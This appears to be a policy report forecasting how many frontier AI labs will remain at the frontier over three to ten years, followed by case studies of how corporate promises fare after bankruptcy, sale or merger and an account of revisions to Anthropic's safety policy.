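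The average probability that a company exits over the three years is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185. If each company exited independently with that probability, the chance that all five survive would be 0.815⁵ = 0.36. The expected number of survivors is 4.1 whether or not exits are independent, but the probability distribution of the number of survivors is very different.

| Labs surviving | With a possible bust | Independent exits, same average rate |
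|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 5.6% | 0.5% |

A shared risk makes it more likely both that no lab fails and that nearly all of them do. The chance that at most one lab survives is 11 times as high as it would be if labs failed independently, so a forecaster who assumes independence would badly underestimate the risk of a monopoly.

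The 30 percent is an assumption. For comparison, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between two people of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of one in six. With one in six in place of 30 percent, all five labs survive with probability 0.65 and at most one survives with probability 0.03.

But the bet was about a more extreme event than a funding bust. A crash required at least two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic each took in several times the yearly revenue threshold the bet set for them. Investors could still stop funding a lab with growing revenue if its losses were large.

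A bust would not threaten all the labs equally either, because Google and Amazon can pay for their labs out of other profits. If those two each had a 0.1 probability of exiting in a bust, and the three independent labs each had a 0.77 probability, the average would still be about 0.5 and the expected number of survivors would be about 2.5. Google and Amazon would account for 1.8 of that 2.5.

### Losing a place at the frontier and gaining one

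With a six-month cut-off, a surviving lab can lose its place at the frontier through one late or disappointing release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which explains why Amodei considered a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model very substantial. A six-week delay would bring a lab that was already four and a half months behind to the cut-off if its rivals kept their schedules.

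Let *k* be the yearly chance that a surviving lab drops out of the leading group, and E the number of labs that join the group each year. The number of frontier labs after *t* years is then

N_t = (1 − h)(1 − k) N_(t−1) + E

New arrivals can be start-ups or existing companies that catch up, such as SpaceX. They face the same risks as the original labs, starting the year after they arrive.

The historical rates at which leaders lost their places already include leaders that exited, so *k* should cover only the additional risk. With *h* at 4.5 percent and *k* at 2 percent, a lab has a 6.4 percent chance of losing its place each year, close to the 5.8 percent rate for American chip sellers. With *h* at 13.7 percent and *k* at 8 percent, the chance is 20.6 percent, the same as the rate for the leading phone makers of 2007.

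Estimates of E range widely. The lowest come from arguments that start-ups can no longer catch up. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, forecasts when six well-funded new labs will first have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it is in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if reporting and independent experts credibly place the model at that level.

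| Lab | Founder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | November 2027 | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | June 2028 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | July 2028 | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | August 2029 | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | June 2029 | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | September 2030 | June 2039 |

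The reasons are mostly about resources. Of the six companies, Thinking Machines has the highest median forecast for computing power at the end of 2028, about 0.9 gigawatts, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards ten. Reflection rents computers from SpaceX, a competitor, for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Reflection's first model scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when the fifth-best model scored 54. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before any of the six becomes a serious competitor.

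The dates still imply a fair amount of entry. Drawing a straight line between the dates in the table gives each of the first three labs about a 50 percent chance of reaching the frontier by the end of 2031, and each of the other three about 20 percent. That adds up to about two new frontier labs in five years, or 0.4 a year. The definition is strict enough that even Google would have failed it on October 27, when Anthropic and OpenAI made all of the top five models. An index of language tests could also miss success by AMI Labs, which is working on models of the physical world.

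Recent history suggests faster entry. The investment firm Sequoia Capital recalled that five "finalists" had seemed to emerge in about 2024: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. Moonshot and Amazon's own lab have since come within six months of the frontier, while neither Meta nor xAI's successor at SpaceX was known to be that close in December 2026. Two arrivals in about two and a half years is 0.8 a year. If Meta and SpaceX have both dropped out, the exit rate among the five finalists was roughly 20 percent a year.

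An estimate of entry also depends on what counts as a new frontier lab. Traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* asked whether DeepSeek's R1 already qualified and whether a new lab could qualify by adapting another lab's open-weight model.

### Illustrative ranges for three, five and ten years

The calculation needs four assumptions, and each of them could be wrong.

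| Assumption | Few labs | Middle | Many labs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs at the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | Less than six months behind on December 3, 2026 |
| Yearly exit rate, *h* | 13.7% | 9% | 4.5% | Dot-com start-ups; a judgement between the two; net decline in DRAM makers |
| Yearly chance that a survivor falls behind, *k* | 8% | 5% | 2% | Chosen so that total losses match phone makers at one end and chip sellers at the other |
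| New frontier labs a year, E | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | One a decade; FutureSearch's dates; arrivals since about 2024 |

In the middle case, a lab's chance of staying at the frontier each year is 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645. After three years, 5 × 0.8645³ = 3.2 of today's five labs remain there. New labs arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year, and those that remain after three years add 1.0, for a total of 4.3 before rounding.

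| Years from now | Today's five still at the frontier | Middle case | All frontier labs | Middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5–4.1 | 3.2 | 2.7–6.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.6–3.6 | 2.4 | 1.9–7.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.5–2.6 | 1.2 | 1–8.6 | 3.4 |

The formula gives 0.9 labs for the lowest ten-year case, but the table lists one because the lab with the best model is at the frontier by definition.

In the middle case, the number of frontier labs falls by only about a third in ten years, but roughly two-thirds of the labs then at the frontier are new. That might satisfy a regulator who only wanted several competitors, but only one of today's five companies would still be at the frontier, which is a problem for anyone relying on promises those five had made.

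The ranges cover different assumptions about average rates, not every outcome possible at those rates. A bust could leave one or two labs even when the expected number is four. The 9 percent in the middle case is a judgement about how far rich owners offset rising training costs, so the middle case is not strictly the most likely one.

### Comparing the result with published forecasts

The question that dschwarz and colleagues put to Metaculus users was still open in autumn 2025, about two months before its deadline. The users estimated that there would be six labs at the end of that year, with a range of 4.6 to 8.1, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). Forecasters had little reason to doubt which companies would exist two months later, so much of that range probably came from uncertainty about which ones qualified.

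The estimate itself was reasonable. It had been 5.6 in September, and Manifold users estimated 5.5. Benedict Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with similar models in February 2026. Four labs met the Metaculus definition of a frontier lab in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Six labs at the end of 2025 would mean a net gain of two in less than three years.

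Related questions show how quickly new labs could qualify as frontier labs. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened on May 2, 2023 and resolved "yes" on September 6. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) allowed more than two and a half years but resolved "yes" within one year. But GPT-4 was still well ahead of every other model in September 2023, so a lab could evidently qualify without being close to the best.

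Definitions based on computing power can be looser still. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) calls a lab "leading" if, within the last two years, it did a training run with at least 1% of the computing used in the largest run up to that time. Epoch AI found that the computing used for the largest runs grew 4.6-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gap equals about three years (4.6³ ≈ 97). The lab's run may also be two years old, so a "leading" lab could be about five years behind.

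Epoch AI's own forecast counts models instead of companies. Its median projection for 2030 is 11 models trained with more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest run. The conservative projection is 3 and the aggressive one is 56. These scenarios differ mainly in how much developers spend and how many of them can afford it. The most expensive computing cluster costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

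Estimating the number of labs from the number of models requires an assumption about how many models each developer has. In the conservative scenario, there are three models and only one or two developers keep spending at the frontier, which implies 1.5 to 3 models per developer. At that rate, the median of 11 models implies four to seven labs. The middle case above gives 4.1 labs for the end of 2030. It should be lower than Epoch AI's figure because the tenfold difference in computing that Epoch AI allows is about 18 months of growth, three times the six-month cut-off used here. Epoch AI's model did not forecast the number of developers, so Epoch AI recommended forecasting it separately.

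### How far ahead to look

The forecast depends heavily on how many years it covers, whichever exit rate is right. After one year, 4.0 of today's five labs remain at the frontier under the least favourable assumptions above and 4.7 under the most favourable, a difference of 0.7. Under the middle assumptions, 3.1 fewer labs remain after ten years than after one.

The forecast should extend to the point when it matters which companies are at the frontier. For many forecasters, that is when AI research is automated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.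 They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. Their methods give different dates. Adjusting the model to fit METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, a simple extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September, and extrapolating how much the labs say AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028.

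If the 2027 date is right, the labs that automate AI research will almost certainly be among those that lead today. Earlier shakeouts were much slower. The shakeout stage lasted an average of 17 years for the products Agarwal and Gort studied, and the number of major DRAM makers took about 26 years to fall from 20 to six. Even among tyre makers, whose shakeout was unusually severe, 44 percent of producers were still in business seven years after the peak. We can therefore infer little from historical exit rates about who will lead in 2027, except that there is a modest chance that one or two of the five will be gone.

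They matter more if the date slips, as the group's dates have before. *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known, described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later still if the growth of computing power slowed. In July, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

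Another update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had hardly changed, but the group made its large revision in November. It may well change its forecast again, since it changed it this much within three months.

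If automated research arrives at the end of 2029 instead of 2027, the middle case leaves 3.2 of today's five at the frontier. If it arrives at the end of 2031, 2.4 remain, and at the end of 2036, 1.2. A forecaster who is unsure of the date can average over the possibilities. With a 50 percent chance of one year, 30 percent of three and 20 percent of ten, the expected number is

0.5 × 4.3 + 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.4

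Short delays hardly affect this forecast. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate the proposal. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. In the middle case, four more months would lower the expected number of survivors among today's five labs by about 0.2.

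A long slowdown would make the historical rates much more relevant. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Over ten years, many of the companies bound by such an agreement could be sold, fall behind or close. The historical rates might not apply, though. A lab that could not release better models might lose investors but would also save the cost of training them.

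### What would change the forecast

The starting number can drop without any change in the industry. Amazon's best model was 177 days behind on December 3. Unless Amazon releases a better one, it will pass the six-month limit within a week of that date, and the count will fall from five to four.

Automated research could also shrink the leading group without any company exiting. If one lab progressed three times as fast as a rival, its lead would grow in three months by six months of progress at the rival's pace, though the rival might still be profitable.

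Forecasters can also learn too much from a quiet period. Suppose someone begins with even odds that the true exit rate is 4.5 or 13.7 percent. The chance that all five labs survive two years is 63 percent at the lower rate and 23 percent at the higher one. Two years without an exit would therefore raise the probability of the lower rate to

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.23) = 0.73

But if exits mostly happen in busts, two good years are weak evidence of what would happen in a bad one. Two exits in one year would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 87 percent and suggesting that the labs' risks were linked.

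| Observation | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| Investors refuse to fund a leading lab's next model | Raise the chance of a bust, and the exit rate for every independent lab |
| A bust comes and the independent labs survive it | Lower the exit rate much more than after the same number of good years |
| A lab founded since 2024 comes within six months of the best model | Raise the number of new labs a year |
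| Reflection and Thinking Machines stop training large models | Lower it towards one a decade |
| The second-best lab falls more than six months behind | Reduce the count to one, and use a higher rate for falling behind |
| Two frontier labs merge | Reduce the count by one, and ask who controls the combined company |
| 2028 ends without automated AI research | Use the five- and ten-year results |
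| Governments agree to a slowdown lasting many years | Use the ten-year results, but estimate new exit rates |

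## What happens to a company's promises after bankruptcy, sale or merger

More dot-coms were sold than closed, so some of today's frontier labs could have new owners within a few years. Whether a new owner has to keep the old company's promises depends on how the company made them and how the lawyers structured the deal.

### What binds a successor

A successor is a company that takes over another company's business. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab, promises that outside experts will test each of its models before release. It could do so in a blog post, a contract with a large customer, or its charter, the founding document that sets out a company's purpose and its owners' powers. A regulator could order the testing after an investigation, or a legislature could require it of every lab.

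If Larkfield merges into another company, its contracts and debts generally pass to the combined company under American law. If a buyer acquires Larkfield's shares instead, Larkfield remains the same legal company with the same obligations. But the buyer can appoint new directors, who can delete the blog post and, with the buyer's votes, rewrite the charter.

In an asset sale, the buyer might acquire a company's models and computers but not the company itself. The buyer generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. Courts make exceptions when the sale is in effect a merger, when the buyer is the old company under a new name, or when the sale is meant to cheat creditors.

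A bankrupt company can also abandon a contract that both sides are still carrying out. The customer can then claim damages, but has to share whatever money is left with the other creditors. The court can let a buyer take the company's assets free of most earlier claims.

Larkfield would keep its obligations after a hire-and-license deal. It would still owe its customer an outside test of every new model, but it would have no researchers left to build new models.

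The table gives the usual position in the United States. The wording of a particular contract or order can change it.

| Promise | Bankruptcy | Sale of assets | Merger | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Lapses unless the buyer adopts it | Lapses unless the buyer adopts it | New management can withdraw it | Stays with the old company |
| Contract | The company can abandon it and owe damages | Passes if the buyer takes it on | Passes to the combined company | Stays with the old company |
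| Charter provision | A reorganisation can replace it | Stays with the seller | Ends if the old charter ends | Stays with the old company |
| Regulator's order | Duties to act usually continue; fines may go unpaid | Passes if the order covers successors or the buyer agrees | Usually passes | Usually stays with the old company |
| Statute | Still applies | Applies to the buyer if it does what the law regulates | Applies to the combined company on the same condition | Applies to the hiring company on the same condition |

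A public pledge can have some legal force without a contract. American law forbids businesses from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to customers as deception. It used this power in 2000 against a failed dot-com called Toysmart.

### Toysmart's customer list

Toysmart sold educational toys online and promised in its privacy policy never to share customers' personal information with a third party. In May 2000 it announced that it was closing, and it then offered its customer list for sale. Some of the records contained children's names and birthdates. The FTC sued Toysmart that July. According to the FTC's announcement of the lawsuit, it had learned of the offer from TRUSTe, a nonprofit that had certified Toysmart's privacy policy.

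Toysmart settled within weeks. Under the terms the FTC announced, Toysmart could sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a company in a related business that agreed to follow the original privacy policy. The buyer could not use the existing data in new ways unless customers actively agreed. If Toysmart did not complete such a sale within a year, it had to destroy the list.

The commissioners approved these terms three to two, with Orson Swindle and Sheila Anthony voting against. Swindle objected to any sale because "'never' really means never". Anthony did not think that being in a similar business made a buyer trustworthy, and wanted customers to decide for themselves.

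Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that the bankruptcy court declined to accept the settlement that August. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports that the following January, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60 percent of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The list covered 250,000 customers, so the payment came to 20 cents per customer. According to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*, 44 state attorneys general supported the deal, and Disney was in effect paying to end bad publicity.

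No outsider bought Toysmart's customer list, so the company kept its promise in the end. But the law did not clearly require this, since the FTC had been willing to allow a sale. The outcome depended on a rich part-owner with a reputation to protect.

### The 2005 change to bankruptcy law

Congress responded in 2005 with new rules on selling personal information in bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute traces them to Toysmart and a similar case involving Living.com. The rules apply when a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information to outsiders. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who reports on what customers would lose and how to protect them. To approve the sale, the court must also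 find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the ombudsmen have achieved little. Their reports often copy earlier ones and recommend the Toysmart conditions whatever the facts of the case. The median ombudsman spent about 30 hours on a case and charged about $13,900, which came out of the money available to creditors. Bankrupt companies therefore try to avoid having one, for example by stating in advance that a sale will comply with their policy.

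Buyers also resist the recommendations. When the bookseller Borders failed, its ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before receiving some of their data. Barnes & Noble replied that most customers would ignore the request and that this would destroy the value of the purchase.

These rules cover only personal information. If an AI lab went bankrupt, an ombudsman might examine what happened to its users' conversations, but would have no duty to examine the lab's promises about testing dangerous models.

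### 23andMe's DNA data

The 2005 rules had a major test when 23andMe, which analysed customers' DNA from saliva samples, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers, and hackers had obtained the data of about 7 million people in 2023. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the company, made the highest bid, at $305 million. More than 30 states objected at first, and five were still opposed when Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale in June.

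The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, recommended that 23andMe get each customer's express consent. He thought typical customers had not understood that a bankrupt 23andMe could sell their data, partly because the company had changed its privacy statement 22 times and many customers rarely logged in. The law firm Loeb & Loeb disagreed in *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), pointing out that a buyer could take over the business and keep the same privacy promises, and that Richards had not explained why such a sale would break them.

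In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri case *In re 23andMe Holding Co.*, 23andMe and TTAM argued that a bankrupt company could ignore state privacy laws as long as its own privacy policy allowed the sale. Judge Walsh rejected this argument because it would have let a company escape state law by publishing a loose policy, while a company with no policy would still have to obey.

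Walsh then decided that only 23andMe's formal privacy policy on the day it filed for bankruptcy mattered, not the many other assurances on its website. Every version of the policy since 2007 had warned customers that a buyer of the business might get their data. Walsh accepted that a company could loosen its policy just before filing, but thought this would do limited harm because state law would still apply. A voluntary AI safety pledge may have no state law behind it, so a last-minute change could do more damage.

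The rest of the case depended on how the sale was structured. Several states require a customer's express consent before a company transfers genetic data. 23andMe planned to move its data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh ruled that these laws did not cover the first step and did not regulate who owned the subsidiary. Credit Slips' *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025) agrees that the whole case depended on the first step. A law that restricted the transfer of a dangerous AI model might have the same gap, because a buyer could acquire the company that held the model.

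TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data. According to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*, TTAM also agreed to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days and, in any later bankruptcy or change of control, to transfer genetic data only to a qualified American organisation that adopted TTAM's policies. The bankruptcy court also ordered independent audits. California tried to stop the sale but failed in three courts, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*, and the sale closed in July 2025.

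The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, kept the legal claims over the 2023 hack. A year later, Walsh ruled that its bankruptcy plan barred California from seeking money over the hack but not other remedies, as Stempel (2026) reports in *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*. In October 2026, Chrome agreed to pay California $6 million anyway, subject to court approval, as the California Attorney General's Office (2026) reports in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*.

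The business therefore went to a buyer that had promised to protect customers in future, while the old company, which no longer ran the business, remained responsible for past failures. If a lab were sold the same way, people harmed by its earlier models might have claims only against a company with little money.

TTAM was an unusually favourable buyer. Its founder had run 23andMe, it planned to continue the same business, and it needed the court's approval while dozens of states were objecting. A buyer that wanted the data for something else would have had more reason to resist keeping 23andMe's promises.

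### WhatsApp and DeepMind

Larger companies acquired the messaging service WhatsApp and DeepMind in 2014, while both were doing well, and both had sought to protect some independence. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, and WhatsApp's founders told users that nothing would change for them. The FTC wrote to Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp still had to honour its privacy promises, and that it needed users' express consent before using previously collected data in ways that broke those promises.

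In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having this data used for Facebook's advertising and product suggestions. WhatsApp treated silence as agreement, although the FTC had called for express consent in its letter.

The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had said it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically, but the Commission found that this had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. The fine was not for breaking a promise to users. It was less than one percent of the purchase price, and the Commission did not reverse its approval.

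Data protection law was more effective. After Britain's data regulator intervened, WhatsApp paused sharing British users' data for advertising. In 2018 it signed an undertaking not to share personal data with Facebook until the sharing could comply with the European Union's new data protection law. The law applied to both companies directly, so the regulator did not need to show that Facebook had inherited WhatsApp's promise.

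DeepMind's case concerns AI safety more directly. When Google bought DeepMind, news reports said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, later said that the terms also ruled out military use. Google never published the names of the board's members. If these terms were in a private contract, outsiders could not read or enforce them, and the founders who might have enforced them now worked for Google.

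DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to stop supplying military organisations, according to *Time*. Google's published principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons until the company removed it in February 2025. The ban Hassabis described might still exist in some form, but the public cannot check.

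### Inflection's commitments after its staff left

In July 2023 seven companies, including Inflection and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release and to protect unreleased models from theft.

Eight months later, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that staff and their know-how are central to an AI developer, and that the team could continue its product plans at Microsoft. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Its decision concerned competition and did not make Microsoft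 responsible for Inflection's safety commitments.

This made little difference in practice, because the researchers moved to Microsoft, which had also signed the White House commitments. If it had not signed, the commitments would not have obliged it to test the researchers' next model.

Inflection still exists and has its own commitments, including a further set it signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after losing its team. But its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that November that it no longer aimed to build next-generation models. The White House commitments about testing covered only models more powerful than those already available in 2023, so Inflection can keep them without doing anything.

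### xAI's safety framework under SpaceX

xAI was slow to publish its safety policy even before it joined SpaceX. xAI (2025) issued a draft that February and said it would update it within three months. The next version, the xAI risk management framework, is dated August 20, more than six months after the draft.

xAI revised the framework again in December 2025, less than two months before the merger. This version set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. The second limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. The framework also named four tests of dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities.

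The first framework after the merger took effect on June 30, 2026. In it, xAI (2026) says it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", but its release criteria contain no figures. It also says it "may" use public and internal tests for weapons risks, without naming them there. Outsiders could have checked the old limits against published test results, but they can't check the new wording this way.

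In other ways the new framework goes further. It adds large-scale manipulation to the main risks, ranks cyberattacks as a more serious risk than before and includes a promise to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. Much of its terminology comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European rules may explain the changes better than the merger does. xAI had reserved the right in the earlier version to change its approach, so it didn't break a promise when it dropped the limits.

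xAI LLC made the commitments in the new framework. The business has since changed its public name to SpaceXAI (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and Musk announced in October that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). A new name does not end a company's obligations, but SpaceX now launches the models, which is a more practical problem. SpaceX introduced Grok 4.7 in September and reported record results on two tests of its safeguards (Deutscher 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

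The framework thus remains in force in a subsidiary's name, while the parent company controls the subsidiary's budget. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so SpaceX can't go without one, but it has much more freedom over what the framework contains. Because Musk stayed in control, we can't learn from this case what a new owner would have done.

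xAI also illustrates how easily a company can remove a charter provision without any sale. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider the public interest as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024.

### Which promises lasted

| Company | Event | Promise | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart | Bankruptcy | Public pledge on customer data | Kept, after its main owner paid to destroy the data |
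| 23andMe | Bankruptcy and sale | Privacy policy and state laws | The buyer adopted the policy; the form of the sale avoided the consent laws |
| WhatsApp | Acquisition | Public pledge on customer data | Weakened after two years; British law limited the change |
| DeepMind | Acquisition | Private terms on ethics and military use | No independent structure; outsiders can't check the rest |
| Inflection | Hire-and-license deal | Voluntary safety commitments | Stayed with Inflection; Microsoft had its own |
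| xAI | Merger under the same controlling owner | Published safety framework | Still exists, without its two numerical limits |

In these six cases, the promises lasted best when someone outside the company could enforce them, but six is far too few to give a survival rate. If we count the promises of Toysmart and 23andMe as kept and those of WhatsApp and DeepMind as lost, and leave out the two unclear cases, half of the remaining four survived. If we had no opinion about the true rate beforehand, this result would leave a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 19 and 81 percent.

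Even that range assumes the cases are typical, but they are well known mainly because people argued about them. Three of the six are about personal data, which has its own laws and regulators. None shows what happens when an unrelated company buys a frontier lab with a detailed safety policy, or whether a contract or a regulator's order on AI safety would survive such a sale.

Timing also mattered. The states won concessions from TTAM while it still needed a court's approval. The European Commission fined Facebook three years after approving its purchase of WhatsApp, when the deal had already closed. A government that wanted a lab's buyer to keep the lab's safety policy would have the most influence before the sale closed. It would need a legal power to set that condition, because an ordinary merger review considers only competition.

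## Judging whether today's safety commitments would outlast their makers

A lab can drop a safety promise without changing hands or going bankrupt. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, while the same people were running the company and its sales were growing quickly. A forecast of how long labs will survive therefore overstates how long their promises will last.

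Suppose a lab has a 9 percent chance of exit each year, as in the middle case of the forecast, and a 30 percent chance of weakening a particular promise while it is still in business. The chance that the promise survives five years is

(0.91 × 0.70)^5 = 0.10

The share of promises that survive would be 17 percent with no sales or closures and 62 percent with no revisions. The 30 percent revision rate is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, revisions end more promises than sales and closures do.

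### Five questions to ask about a commitment

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The industry in general, or a subsidiary without its own money | A named company and its affiliates |
| Who can change it? | The managers it restrains | Someone outside the company |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody, or only employees | A court or regulator that can find out what happened |
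| What happens when control changes? | The new owner can ignore it | It passes to the new owner |
| What happens if the lab falls behind or runs short of money? | It loosens or lapses | It stays the same, and the lab can still afford it |

A promise that does well on most of these questions can still fail because of one weak answer. If managers can rewrite a promise overnight, a court can enforce only the new version. The answer to the last question depends on what the promise requires the lab to give up. A lab that is losing money can still publish its test results, but it gives up the most by delaying a release when a rival is about to overtake it.

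### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

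Version 3.0 replaced this on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that competition had increased and that effective regulation was lacking.

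Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, depending on its rivals. The promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of safety and delay until it does.

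Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. That may be the usual situation, since Dario Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the original policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one if it had meant to. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. Both sides can be right, since Anthropic had reserved the power to revise the policy, but outsiders can't rely much on commitments that Anthropic can withdraw.

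### Which revisions loosened the policy and which tightened it

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every four months. Several revisions added safeguards or outside checks.

| Date and version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, 2.0 | Full tests at least every six months of further development, instead of every three | Looser | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
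| March 2025, 2.1 | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify when it would need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025, 2.2 | The current security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the greater danger |
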